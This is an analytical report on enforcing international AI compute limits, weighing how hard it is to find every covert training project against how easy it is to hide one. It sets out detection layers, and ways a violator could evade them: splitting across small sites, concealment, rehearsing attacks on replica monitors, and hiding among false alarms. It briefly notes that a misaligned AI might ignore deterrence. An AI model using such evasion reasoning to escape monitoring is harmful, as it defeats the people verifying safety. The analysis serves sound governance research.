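# Finding every covert AI project and hiding one: what the asymmetry means for enforcement

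## The claim that enforcement needs a smaller lead, and the objection to it

In AI governance, enforcement means stopping others from building AI systems above some limit, whether or not they agreed to it. The enforcer would most likely be a state or coalition that already leads in AI. It would fear systems powerful enough to overturn the military balance or escape human control, and above all superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. No such enforcement regime exists yet. US export controls on advanced chips come closest, but they restrict a rival's chip purchases rather than the systems it may train.

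An enforcer's main worry is the covert project, meaning secret AI development above the limit. Its main asset is its margin, meaning its lead over its strongest rival in AI capability and the power AI brings. A common claim, which this report calls the lower-bar claim, is that an enforcer needs a smaller margin than it would need to win a war. To defeat a nuclear-armed rival, the leader must overcome its armed forces, including the submarines and mobile missile launchers designed to survive a first strike. Stopping the same rival's AI programme requires finding the buildings that house its chips and shutting them down, or keeping the chips from arriving.

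### Who comes near to making it

None of the writers discussed here states the claim outright, so one has to assemble it from parts.

Hendrycks (an AI safety researcher), Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Wang (the founder of the data company Scale AI) supply the most important part of the argument. They describe the "relative ease of sabotaging a destabilizing AI project", whether by cyberattacks on a training run or missile strikes on a data centre. Their example is a proposed American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence in a desert compound, which satellites would easily spot and a rival could attack. They contrast this with what a state might need from AI to gain a "strategic monopoly", complete dominance that upends the nuclear balance. It might need sensors that make the ocean transparent and expose submarines, AI that pinpoints every hardened mobile launcher, or a missile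 shield that stops the other side from striking back. The contrast suggests that enforcement by sabotage needs a smaller lead than a strategic monopoly does.

But Hendrycks and colleagues apply the contrast to mutual deterrence between superpowers, where the saboteur needs no lead, because a state that is behind can still wreck the leader's data centre. The sabotage they call easy is against targets that everybody can see. Their programme for tracking chips and stopping smuggling, which they model on the control of uranium, is aimed at weaker opponents, namely terrorists and small pariah states. They are scathing about a voluntary halt among great powers. Without verification, they argue, each side would fear the other's secret work and continue its own.

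The other part of the claim is that military dominance is hard to achieve. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, suggests that a nation with powerful AI facing one three years behind could resemble Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. This is an analogy, not an estimate, and Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, thinks this sort of reasoning skips steps. AI-driven drones need minerals, factories, engineers and supply lines, and a better model provides none of these by itself. If Bauschard is right, dominance requires more than a lead in models, which supports the claim that enforcement needs a smaller lead.

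Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the US leads China by only a few months in AI research and development, far less than those three years, but has about nine times as much computing power. A leading US laboratory has perhaps 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates might make its research 1.9 times as fast. So "the lead" is at least two quantities. A few months is nothing like the marines' advantage over the swordsmen, but nine times the computing power might be a large advantage if it turns into AI workers and AI soldiers.

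A leader that pauses has more time than its lead in months suggests. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a follower that is six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that leak out of the leader's work. If the leader halts, those ideas run out as the gap closes, so the follower needs twelve months to catch up. The numbers are illustrative, but the mechanism is general.

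A state whose lead is too small for conquest could trade it for a settlement. Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that shares chips among its members and denies them to adversaries, then draws in other countries by making membership steadily more attractive and life outside steadily less so. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) makes coordination with authoritarian governments the last of three steps towards slower development, and warns that compliance is hard to verify. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and wants talks with China while export controls stay in place. The plan is to use a lead as bargaining power, not to police every data centre on Earth, and Amodei does not claim that policing would be the easier task.

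In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. Lifland therefore thinks the United States should try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. The fallback, if China seems determined to race regardless, is for the United States to proceed as slowly as it can without losing while working to slow China down. In this argument, the short lead is why enforcement is necessary. The claim that enforcement needs a smaller lead also requires a short lead to be enough to make enforcement work, which is a separate and much more doubtful point.

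### What there is to find

The claim depends on AI projects being physically large and fragile, which has been true of the most advanced systems. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers until the model performs well on its training data. Researchers measure the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that this takes. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gave a figure of about 10^25 FLOP for the most powerful systems of 2024. A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), relays a more recent statement from Anthropic that most of the models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP.

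Only specialised chips can do that much arithmetic in a reasonable time. Because many kinds are in use, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing power of a single H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and a big run might get 40% of that in practice. At this rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. Each draws around 700 watts, so the chips alone would need about 20 megawatts, and networking and cooling would add to that. The chips must also exchange results constantly, so developers have usually put them close together in large buildings with heavy power lines.

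Anthropic, in a paper on two scenarios for 2028, calls compute, the usual shorthand for chips, data centres and electricity together, the most important ingredient of frontier AI. An enforcer can also hope to see it. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a large training run as "a reasonably visible industrial event" that leaves evidence before the model is finished. Most proposals therefore set a compute threshold, an amount of computation or a size of cluster above which a rule applies. The threshold is an imperfect proxy for danger, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same amount of computation, and some models improve when they compute for longer on each answer, with no new training run. The forum user who relayed Anthropic's figure concluded that unmonitored clusters may soon be big enough to matter, if they aren't already.

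Checking compliance then means testing a state's declaration for correctness (whether what it says is true) and completeness (whether it leaves anything out). Suppose a state declares ten data centres with 200,000 chips between them. Inspectors can test correctness by visiting the ten, counting the chips and examining the records of what ran on them. But counting chips at the declared sites can't establish whether there is an eleventh. Wasil and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between unauthorised training, which can happen inside a known facility, and unauthorised data centres. They say any method should give reliable warnings, early enough to arrive before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage.

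### The objection

The objection to the lower-bar claim is almost entirely about completeness. Stated as premises, it runs like this:

1. The enforcer must find every significant covert project.
2. The rival needs only one that stays hidden.
3. No search proves a negative.
4. One success could be decisive.

The objector therefore concludes that enforcement needs a nearly perfect search and is at least as hard to achieve as military dominance.

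The objection is that an enforcer has to find every covert AI project, while a violator needs to hide only one. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the same pattern in cyberattacks on power grids and water systems, where the attacker needs a single overlooked flaw and the defenders have to patch them all.

The premise that the enforcer must find every significant project depends on how much compute makes a project significant and on how many chips can drop out of the records unnoticed. If a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips, few places on Earth could host the project, and a missing stock of that size would be hard to overlook. If it takes 1,000, the enforcer is looking for something much closer to an ordinary commercial building.

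The rival needs to keep only one project hidden, which is correct as arithmetic, though it assumes that the projects are independent, so that finding nine has no effect on the tenth. But a captured document or a defecting engineer at one site might lead to the others, and a single proven violation might bring penalties on the whole programme. Judging the claim means comparing how much one discovery helps the enforcer with how much one escape helps the rival.

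Nobody seriously disputes the premise that it is impossible to prove that no covert AI project exists. Wasil and colleagues concede that no single detection method is foolproof and hope to cover the gaps in one method with another. Daley accepts the premise and asks only that the enforcer detect consequential cheating early enough to respond. A search that finds nothing can still be good evidence that there is no covert project if it would probably have found one. How good depends on how powerful the available methods are, what inspectors may examine, and how much doubt a government will accept.

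Finding every covert project is more urgent if a single success could be decisive. It could give the project's owner a strategic monopoly, or the owner could lose control of the system, in which case everyone loses, including the rival. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how either could happen if AI takes over AI research, with 10,000 copies of a capable system each working at 100 times human speed. Even if overall progress sped up only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year. But this depends on the hidden project succeeding before anyone finds and stops it, using only the chips it could hide. In Gan's model, a secret advance needs twelve months to reach a frozen frontier at the start of a pause, but under six months two years later, because compute keeps growing.

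Even if all four premises hold, they show only that enforcement requires a very thorough search, not that such a search requires a large lead in AI. Inspectors get their right of entry from a treaty. Customs records and satellite images come from ordinary statecraft, and control over the chip supply comes from owning the factories or being allied with whoever does. A six-month lead in models might add little to any of these, and even with a three-year lead, an enforcer might leave a basement unsearched. The objector still has to show that only a larger lead can provide the missing thoroughness.

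### Three settings

How much force the objection has depends on who is hiding the project, and from whom.

When a rival consents to an agreement, it accepts the limit and lets others check that it complies. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, as Gan summarises it, has the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips, and training happens only in audited clusters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt until development can proceed safely. It rates its own scheme as technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but admits that the political will is missing. Anthropic's condition for any meaningful pause, quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations'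 *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, is that each party can verify that the others have stopped. Consent gives inspectors access and declarations they can test, but a party could still hide a data centre it has not declared. Consent is also hard to get from the side that is ahead because, as Daley points out, a leader that expects its lead to become permanent has little reason to accept monitoring.

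An imposed regime has to work without the rival's help. Examples include Lifland's fallback of slowing down an unwilling China, chip denial, and sabotage. The enforcer has only its national technical means, the satellites and other intelligence tools that work without the other side's cooperation, plus whatever control it has over the chip supply. The rival can use a whole state to keep its project secret, and may have nuclear weapons to deter a raid. The objection therefore most threatens the lower-bar claim in this setting, which is unfortunately also where the claim would be most useful, since a rival that consents doesn't need to be overpowered. Unwilling states can become willing, though. Amodei's coalition is in effect a way to persuade them, and if it worked, a modest lead would secure access that no satellite could provide.

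Private actors inside a cooperating state could also run covert projects. A company might train above the limit, for example, or a criminal group might fill a warehouse with smuggled chips. Their own government would be looking for them, using police powers, customs files, bank records and electricity meters. It could also have the companies already at the frontier monitored from inside. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work in each of them with employee-like access, and Anthropic has committed to this. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it might make sense to start with domestic regulation and build international coordination from there. A private group can hide far less than a state can, and it has no army to protect what the police find. All of this assumes that the government is cooperating. If officials quietly shelter the company, the enforcer is again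 dealing with an unwilling state, even though that state has signed the agreement.

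## When one hidden site is enough, and when one discovery is enough

Whether finding everything is harder than hiding one thing depends on what the rival has built. Suppose it runs m separate covert projects, each large enough to produce a dangerous system on its own, and the enforcer finds each one with probability p. If the discoveries are independent, the probability of finding all of them is p^m. With five projects and a 90% chance of finding each, that is 0.9^5, or 59%. To have a 95% chance of finding all five, the enforcer would need a 99% chance of finding each.

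The objection is strongest when the rival runs several hidden projects, but splitting its chips leaves fewer for each. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips could supply five projects with 20,000 each, but these count as five separate threats only if 20,000 chips are enough for a dangerous system. If a dangerous system takes the whole stock, the rival can run only one such project, and the enforcer needs only one discovery to stop it.

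The same five projects also give the enforcer five chances to learn that the rival is cheating. The probability of missing all of them is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. So the enforcer will almost certainly find at least one project, but there is a 41% chance that it will miss at least one. If evidence from any one project reliably exposed the rest, the chance of finding all five would rise from 59% to more than 99.99%. A competent rival would keep the projects separate, so the actual chance is presumably somewhere in between. The formula p^m applies only if finding one project doesn't help the enforcer find the others.

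### One project in twenty places

Now suppose the rival has a single project and spreads it over n sites by distributed training, in which separate sites train one model and exchange updates over a network. Finding any one site exposes the project. If the enforcer finds each site with probability q, independently of the others, it finds at least one with probability 1-(1-q)^n. For twenty sites and a 10% chance of finding each, this is 88%, and every site the rival adds makes exposure more likely.

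The rival would therefore split a project only if small sites are much harder to find than large ones. If the enforcer has a 90% chance of finding one large site, splitting it into twenty lowers the overall risk of discovery only when the chance of finding each small site is below about 11%. If every chip carried the same independent risk of exposure wherever it was, splitting would make no difference. Splitting helps the rival when sites below a certain size don't look unusual.

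But 88% is the chance of proving a violation, not of ending it. On average, the enforcer in this example finds two of the twenty sites, and its chance of finding half or more is about seven in a million. Unless the sites it finds lead it to the others, roughly 90% of the chips remain.

Whether the training run survives depends partly on the training method. In ordinary training, every machine waits for all the others after each batch of data, so losing a site would at least interrupt the work. *If you can't trust, then verify*, a forum post on monitoring data centres, describes newer methods in which groups of computers train separately for many steps and synchronise only occasionally. Some recent versions skip machines that fall behind and tolerate faults better. With methods like these, losing two of twenty sites might slow the rival by little more than a tenth.

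Under an agreement, proof may be enough anyway, because the penalties fall on the state and not on the site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, lists sanctions, export controls, the withdrawal of security guarantees, and cyber or physical attacks among the possible responses. The other parties could also stop complying. A single discovery achieves much less under an imposed regime, because the rival never promised anything. The enforcer has confirmed what it suspected and still has eighteen sites to find.

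### Six layers, and how they could fail together

The enforcer can also use several methods to look for the same project. If the methods fail independently, the chance that all of them miss it is the product of their separate chances of missing it. Wasil and colleagues hope to cover one method's gaps with another, which works only if the methods have different gaps.

Baker and colleagues develop the idea furthest. They divide verification into four tasks: checking that declared computing was done as declared, that it was within the rules, that known clusters did no undeclared computing, and that there are no unknown clusters. They describe six "largely independent" layers, each of which would cover all four tasks if fully built.

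| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep records of their own activity for confidential analysis | Hardware flaws and untrusted suppliers; older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Separate devices copy data passing between chips and compare it with declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters estimate how much computing took place, for instance from power use | Estimates are imprecise, and some technical problems are unsolved |
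| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely and have reasons to do so | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well accomplices lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, intercepted signals and hacking | Effectiveness is unclear, and third parties can't easily check the results |

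The division into tasks gives the violator a choice. As Baker and colleagues point out, a rational cheat attacks whichever task the verifier does worst, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance at the weakest task. A regime that catches 99% of false declarations and 40% of hidden clusters catches a sensible cheat 40% of the time. (They add that a cheat could also combine small violations of several kinds, which this rule ignores.)

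Finding a covert project at an undeclared site depends on the search for unknown clusters, and the six layers overlap more in that search than their number suggests. Taps and power meters are installed in data centres that the inspectors already know about. The technical layers reach a hidden site only indirectly, either by tracking chips from the factory to their destruction or by building chips and servers that block unapproved work. Both methods require the verifier to reach the hardware early. Baker and colleagues concede that existing chips are a problem for the first method, and that the second offers only partial redundancy, since somebody must still find the chip factories and perhaps the older clusters. A stock of chips that never entered the records would therefore escape all three technical layers.

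Insecure hardware is another likely common cause. Nearly every technical method needs some device to report accurately while an adversary with a state's resources tries to corrupt it. Individual researchers on small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips. Separate monitoring devices face a similar problem, but they are easier to protect than the AI chips themselves because their makers can design them for security alone and the verifier can choose the supplier.

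The three layers based on people also share a weakness, because they all rely on the difficulty of keeping a large group quiet. The published credits for OpenAI's GPT-4 list 287 contributors, and those for Google's first Gemini model list 1,254. If a state can do the work with a few dozen carefully chosen people, there are fewer who might blow the whistle, be interviewed or be recruited by a foreign agency. Automating AI research makes such small teams more feasible, though Baker and colleagues expect that people will still build and maintain the data centres.

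Intelligence work can also go wrong at the start. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes agencies first identifying the people and organisations likely to do forbidden research, then investigating them. The tools include intercepted communications, financial records of chip rentals or hiring, interviews with researchers and those close to them, and sting operations in which agents pose as recruiters for an illegal project. Because these methods differ, a project that leaves no trace in bank records might still come up in a conversation. But if the real team isn't on the list of suspects, all of these methods may be aimed at the wrong people.

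Suppose, as an invented example, that each of the six layers has a 50% chance of missing a particular covert project.

- If the layers fail independently, all six miss with probability 0.5^6, about 1.6%, so the enforcer detects the project 98% of the time.
- If the three technical layers always fail together, and so do the three layers based on people, there are in effect only two layers. Both miss with probability 0.5^2, or 25%, and detection falls to 75%.
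- If all six fail together, the enforcer has one layer and detection is 50%.

Each layer on its own is the same in all three cases. A milder form of dependence does nearly as much damage. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the rival has both unrecorded chips and a tiny, loyal staff, a combination that defeats every layer. Even if the layers are otherwise independent, the enforcer can't push its chance of missing the project below 20%, however many layers it adds.

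Dependence can also help the enforcer. Baker and colleagues argue that beating a technical layer takes people, for instance to find a flaw in a chip, physically tamper with it or slip an altered design into a factory, and any of them could talk. A rival that has defeated the technical layers is therefore probably more exposed to whistleblowers and spies, so the chance that every layer misses the project could be lower than the product of their individual chances of missing it. I don't expect the two effects to cancel exactly, and no published data show which is larger.

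There is also little basis for replacing the invented 50% with a better estimate. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, finds that public information is a poor guide to what intelligence agencies achieve when they combine all their methods. It concludes that nobody can fully rule out a deliberately hidden facility, even one with 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one that size would be difficult.

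Not all six layers are available yet. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical ones until research makes substantial progress. That leaves the three layers based on people, which are also the most likely to fail for a shared reason. An imposed regime would have to rely mainly on national intelligence. Whistleblowers could still come forward, but they would lack the protection of regular private meetings with inspectors.

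### The violator who must stay covert

So far the enforcer has been the one who can't make a mistake. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a monitoring system for declared data centres that puts the evader in that position instead. Taps record short digital fingerprints of the traffic, the verifier later picks samples at random, and both sides rerun the sampled work to see whether it matches.

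Cankaya thinks such a system doesn't have to be impossible to break, even though both sides are states with the best hackers in the world. An openly hostile attacker can try as often as it likes, by any method, but a state that belongs to an agreement wants to keep its cheating secret, and a single failure exposes it. If each forbidden act has a 1% chance of discovery, the chance of getting away with 300 of them is about 5%. The defender can add detection methods until the risk is no longer worth taking.

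According to the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, a covert violator is deterred when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the expected gain. If the chance of detection is 88%, the penalty has to be only slightly larger than the gain, but at 10% it has to be more than ten times as large.

This answers the claim that the enforcer needs a perfect search, because a search that misses some projects can still deter. The argument is weaker when the potential gain is very large. A rival that expects superintelligence to put it beyond punishment will count only the chance of discovery before it succeeds, and perhaps no penalty would outweigh what it hopes to win. One reader of the forum version of Cankaya's paper argued similarly that deterrence works on an adversary that cares what happens to it after discovery, and a misaligned AI model might not care. The same may be true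 of a government that expects to lose everything anyway.

For small risks to compound, the attempts must also be independent of one another. Cankaya acknowledges that a state could secretly rehearse its attacks on a replica of the monitoring system, then use only those that had proved reliable. If the 1% is the chance that a random check lands on the forbidden work, 300 attempts carry a 95% risk. But if it is the chance that a rehearsed attack has an undiscovered flaw, an attack that works the first time will probably work all 300 times, and the total risk stays close to 1%. Cankaya replies that the attacker must get through every layer at once, on every attempt, which is a good reply to the extent that the layers are independent.

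The scheme's largest gap is that it fails if a government and its companies can build data centres that the verifier doesn't know about, because random sampling needs a list to sample from. When another reader raised this objection, Cankaya agreed but treated the problem as out of scope, calling it "a very important, upstream problem" whose solutions are more political than technical. Any delivery or new employee could expose a hidden project, but only if somebody is watching at the time.

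Monitoring could make hidden sites more attractive. Another commenter argued that exact reruns would heavily burden legitimate work, which would push serious users towards unmonitored machines. Cankaya answered that reproducible results are already normal when a finished model answers queries. The commenter accepted this but still thought training would be much harder to rerun.

### Anomalies that a rival can explain away

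The argument from a single slip also assumes that everyone can recognise one. A fingerprint that fails to match might mean cheating, but it might also mean that a cosmic ray flipped a bit in memory or that the checking software misjudged an unusual case. Cankaya argues that deterrence weakens if the violator can pass anomalies off as malfunctions, and that the agreement soon collapses if the verifier treats every malfunction as a violation. The draft cites the mistaken confidence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous signs.

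The sceptics on the forum think this undoes much of the argument. Cankaya's design relies partly on AI agents to inspect samples for forbidden uses, and such agents will raise false alarms. A cheat can keep its violations about as frequent as the false alarms and wait for the verifier to get used to dismissing alarms, without needing to evade the samples. One commenter adds that the false alarms come from the detector itself, so no procedure for handling them can lower the false-alarm rate, and can't see what anyone would build to fix the problem.

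Deniability weakens the search for scattered sites in the same way. In the example with twenty sites, if the enforcer still has a 10% chance of noticing each site but only one sighting in five is clear enough to convince anyone else, the chance of getting convincing evidence from each site is 2%. The chance of getting it from at least one site falls from 88% to 33%.

Cankaya wants the parties to test the system beforehand, so that they know what ordinary malfunctions look like, and to agree on investigative steps that reliably end in a finding of error or malice. The draft doesn't specify those steps. *If you can't trust, then verify* suggests that a neutral third party's computer or a visiting human team could examine a failed check inside the data centre. Baker and colleagues offer a fuller sequence, in which the verifier asks for clarification, investigates the suspect site or staff more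 closely, demands more intrusive checks, and in extreme cases demands that some or all of the state's AI clusters shut down in the meantime. Such a shutdown would cover declared clusters but not a site whose existence is in dispute.

They also suggest partial penalties, to deter a state from building up a serious violation out of many ambiguous ones. If each suspicious incident brings a tenth of the full penalty, ten of them bring the same penalty as one proven violation, so a state can no longer hide among the false alarms without being penalized. But an honest state with ten genuine malfunctions would receive the same penalty.

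## How the compute threshold sets the size of what must be found

An enforcer that has to find every significant covert project must first decide how big a significant project is. One published proposal would require the owner of 50 H100s to register them with an international body, while the others have no rule for a cluster of that size. An enforcer would therefore have far more to look for under the first proposal than under the others.

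*How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten, compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements. Only four specify a threshold: *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI); *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues; *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues; and *Keep the Future Human*, by Aguirre. Governments have also adopted thresholds, mostly for reporting and safety testing, and Rahman (2026) lists three in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* The table converts thresholds based on processing speed into numbers of H100s.

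| Proposal or rule | Total training, in FLOP | Size of cluster |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | Monitoring from 10^22, ban above 10^24 | Registration above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Ban above 10^25 | No figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | Licence from 10^25, ban above 10^27 | Licence from about 100 H100s, ban above about 10,000 |
| Aguirre | Licence from 10^25, ban above 10^27 | Licence from about 1,000 H100s, ban above about 100,000 |
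| EU AI Act | Safety evaluations above 10^25 | No figure |
| California's SB 53 | Transparency duties above 10^26 | No figure |
| US executive order, 2023 to 2025 | Reporting above 10^26 | Reporting above about 100,000 H100s |

The compute thresholds for the bans differ by a factor of a thousand. The minimum size at which a cluster comes under any rule varies more, from 16 H100s for MIRI to 100,000 for the American order, a factor of more than six thousand.

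MIRI's draft is the strictest because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities, but they use computation as a proxy and set the limit cautiously. Their ban begins a little below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025. They expect models below the limit to be safe with the algorithms of that time. A lower limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of existing models, because 50 to 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP and anyone can download many of them.

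The limit of 16 H100s is meant to spare ordinary people. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly anybody would own them by accident. On fairly optimistic assumptions, they would take 7.3 days to reach the compute threshold for monitoring and two years to reach the threshold for the ban.

At the other end, a ban at 10^27 FLOP would have permitted OpenAI's GPT-5, which took about 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train by an estimate that Rahman cites. (Under both proposals with a ban at that level, a developer would still need a licence from 10^25.)

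### One limit in chips, megawatts and months

A limit in FLOP is of little use to a search team until someone converts it into the size of a building. The next table does this under the same assumptions as before, with each H100 running at 40% of its peak speed. It allows about one kilowatt per chip for the whole site, the rule of thumb Koopmanschap and Barten use.

| Training limit | H100s to reach it in 100 days | Power for the site | Time to reach it with 10,000 H100s |
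|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 0.3 MW | 3 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 3 MW | 1 month |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 29 MW | 9½ months |
| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | 290 MW | 8 years |

The last column uses 10,000 H100s because that is about the smallest site that open research has shown satellites can reliably recognise. A hidden site just below that size would exceed MIRI's limit in about three days, but would need eight years to exceed the highest limit, by which time the model would be obsolete.

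A project can also use fewer chips by training for longer. A run of 10^26 FLOP spread over two years needs only about 4,000 H100s and 4 MW, well under the size that satellite imagery reliably reveals. Estimating the size of the target from the threshold therefore also requires an assumption about how long the violator can wait.

### Where the signs give out

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that wherever there are enough chips to break an agreement, those chips must be under control. They divide the work into three sub-problems:

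- preventing escape, so that no monitored facility breaks the rules;
- preventing uncontrolled acquisition, so that every new chip goes into a monitored facility;
- detecting hidden capacity, so that no existing stock of chips above the threshold stays outside the regime.

For each one they look for the enforcement breaking point, the threshold at which a policy stops working. They conclude that detection fails first. Inside a monitored facility, inspectors check each chip individually, so a lower threshold makes inspection more expensive but doesn't stop it from working. As a last resort, they can cut the power. New chips come from a handful of factories, and an enforcer can track their output or, in the worst case, halt it. A low enough threshold might eventually let a small secret factory produce useful chips, but that factory would still be bigger and easier to find than the data centre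 it supplied.

Unlike those two tasks, detecting hidden capacity doesn't start from something the enforcer already knows about. A smaller site also gives off weaker signs and resembles more innocent buildings. If controls on new chips worked perfectly, the enforcer would need to search for hidden capacity only once, when the agreement began. But Koopmanschap and Barten assume that their controls work as designed, and they leave aside how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Their confidence about the two easier tasks therefore applies to a regime that already has both governments' cooperation.

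They then follow the physical signs down through four sizes of site.

A data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents draws something like 100 MW, and satellites, aircraft and electricity records can all reveal it. One with 10,000 draws about 10 MW and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, but its building might cover only 2,000 square metres. A row of cooling towers beside such a small building looks odd, because only 3% of American commercial buildings under roughly 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. Electricity records are less helpful at this size, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw 10 MW around the clock.

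A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers of the kind found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits into a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units, and its 100-kilowatt demand does not stand out among millions of commercial customers. A small site also employs fewer staff and needs fewer permits, so there is less information from people and documents.

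| H100-equivalents | Physical signs without concealment | Physical signs with active concealment |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Satellites, aircraft and electricity records all work | Each method works only partly |
| 10,000 | Satellites and aircraft work, electricity records partly | All three fail |
| 1,000 | Satellites fail, the other two help a little | All three fail |
| 100 | All three fail | All three fail |

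Concealment makes at least a tenfold difference to the size of site that can escape detection. An enforcer can expect to find most unconcealed sites down to 10,000 H100-equivalents, but even a site of 100,000 might escape if it is concealed, though Koopmanschap and Barten say their estimate of what concealment can achieve is very uncertain. Informants and intelligence work might still expose a site that cameras can't identify, and the number of chips missing from the records limits how large any hidden cluster can be.

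### Four misses

The 10 MW figure rests mostly on one piece of open research, a program that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to classify buildings from satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below 10 MW, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

Four misses are very little evidence. The largest was 3.2 MW, so reliable recognition might begin well below 10 MW, or a bigger sample might include misses above 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the result shows only that detection is possible at 10,000 H100-equivalents, not how small a site anyone could find. Intelligence agencies may do better with sharper images and more staff.

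Recognising a data centre in a picture is also different from finding one in a country. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, from a research organisation that maps large data centres, lists cooling equipment, backup generators and substations as the features that identify an AI data centre. But the search usually starts with news, rumours or existing databases. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that Epoch AI expects to miss some obscure sites, and warns that the many data centres below 100 MW could add up to significant computing power. That 100 MW figure is ten times the size at which Clymer's program stopped making mistakes, and companies in the United States mostly aren't trying to hide their data centres.

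Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that satellites can distinguish an AI data centre from any other kind. At best, satellite images can produce a list of candidates, which somebody then has to check.

### Why a safe threshold keeps falling

Even if an enforcer finds a threshold low enough to be safe and high enough to police, it won't stay safe for long, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a dangerous system. Better chips, and training methods that work across many sites, also let developers do the same computation in places that are harder to notice.

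Algorithmic progress has been the faster of these trends. A 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, on which MIRI's draft relies, estimates that the computation needed to reach a given capability has fallen about threefold a year. The cluster an enforcer has to monitor shrinks at the same rate. If a dangerous system takes 10,000 H100s today, it will take about 1,100 in two years and 120 in four. In a little over four years, hardware that once filled a building with conspicuous cooling towers will fit in a shipping container.

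Progress also comes in sudden jumps that the average doesn't show. Ho and colleagues credit the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with a 7.2-fold saving in compute, equal to around two years of ordinary progress. An enforcer can see its threshold going out of date when progress is steady, but might get no warning of a breakthrough. Scher and colleagues also worry about entirely different approaches to AI that may need much less hardware, because a compute threshold would be little use against them.

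Better chips let a data centre get more computing power from the same amount of electricity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a site in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of power for computing equipment, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028. A 10 MW site would hold about 8,400 H100-equivalents at the present ratio and nearly 23,000 at the projected one. If satellites can reliably recognise only sites above 10 MW, the computing power that a site could have below that threshold would nearly triple in two years, even if nobody tried to hide it.

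Growth in computing power also limits how long an agreement lasts. In Gan's example, both sides have reason to cooperate through month 18.9 of a pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, still less than three years.

### Many small sites instead of one

Distributed training could remove the need for a large building. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes between a single developer spreading a training run across several clusters and a community of volunteers each contributing some hardware. Policy debates often confuse the two, but both make a run harder to detect and shut down.

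Rahman, who also works at MIRI, built a simulator to find out whether a well-funded developer could exceed the proposed limits using only sites below the registration line of 16 H100-equivalents, connected by ordinary internet service. It estimates how much efficiency such a network loses compared with a single data centre. The answer depends heavily on how long the developer can keep training, for which Rahman borrows a formula from Epoch AI:

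T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

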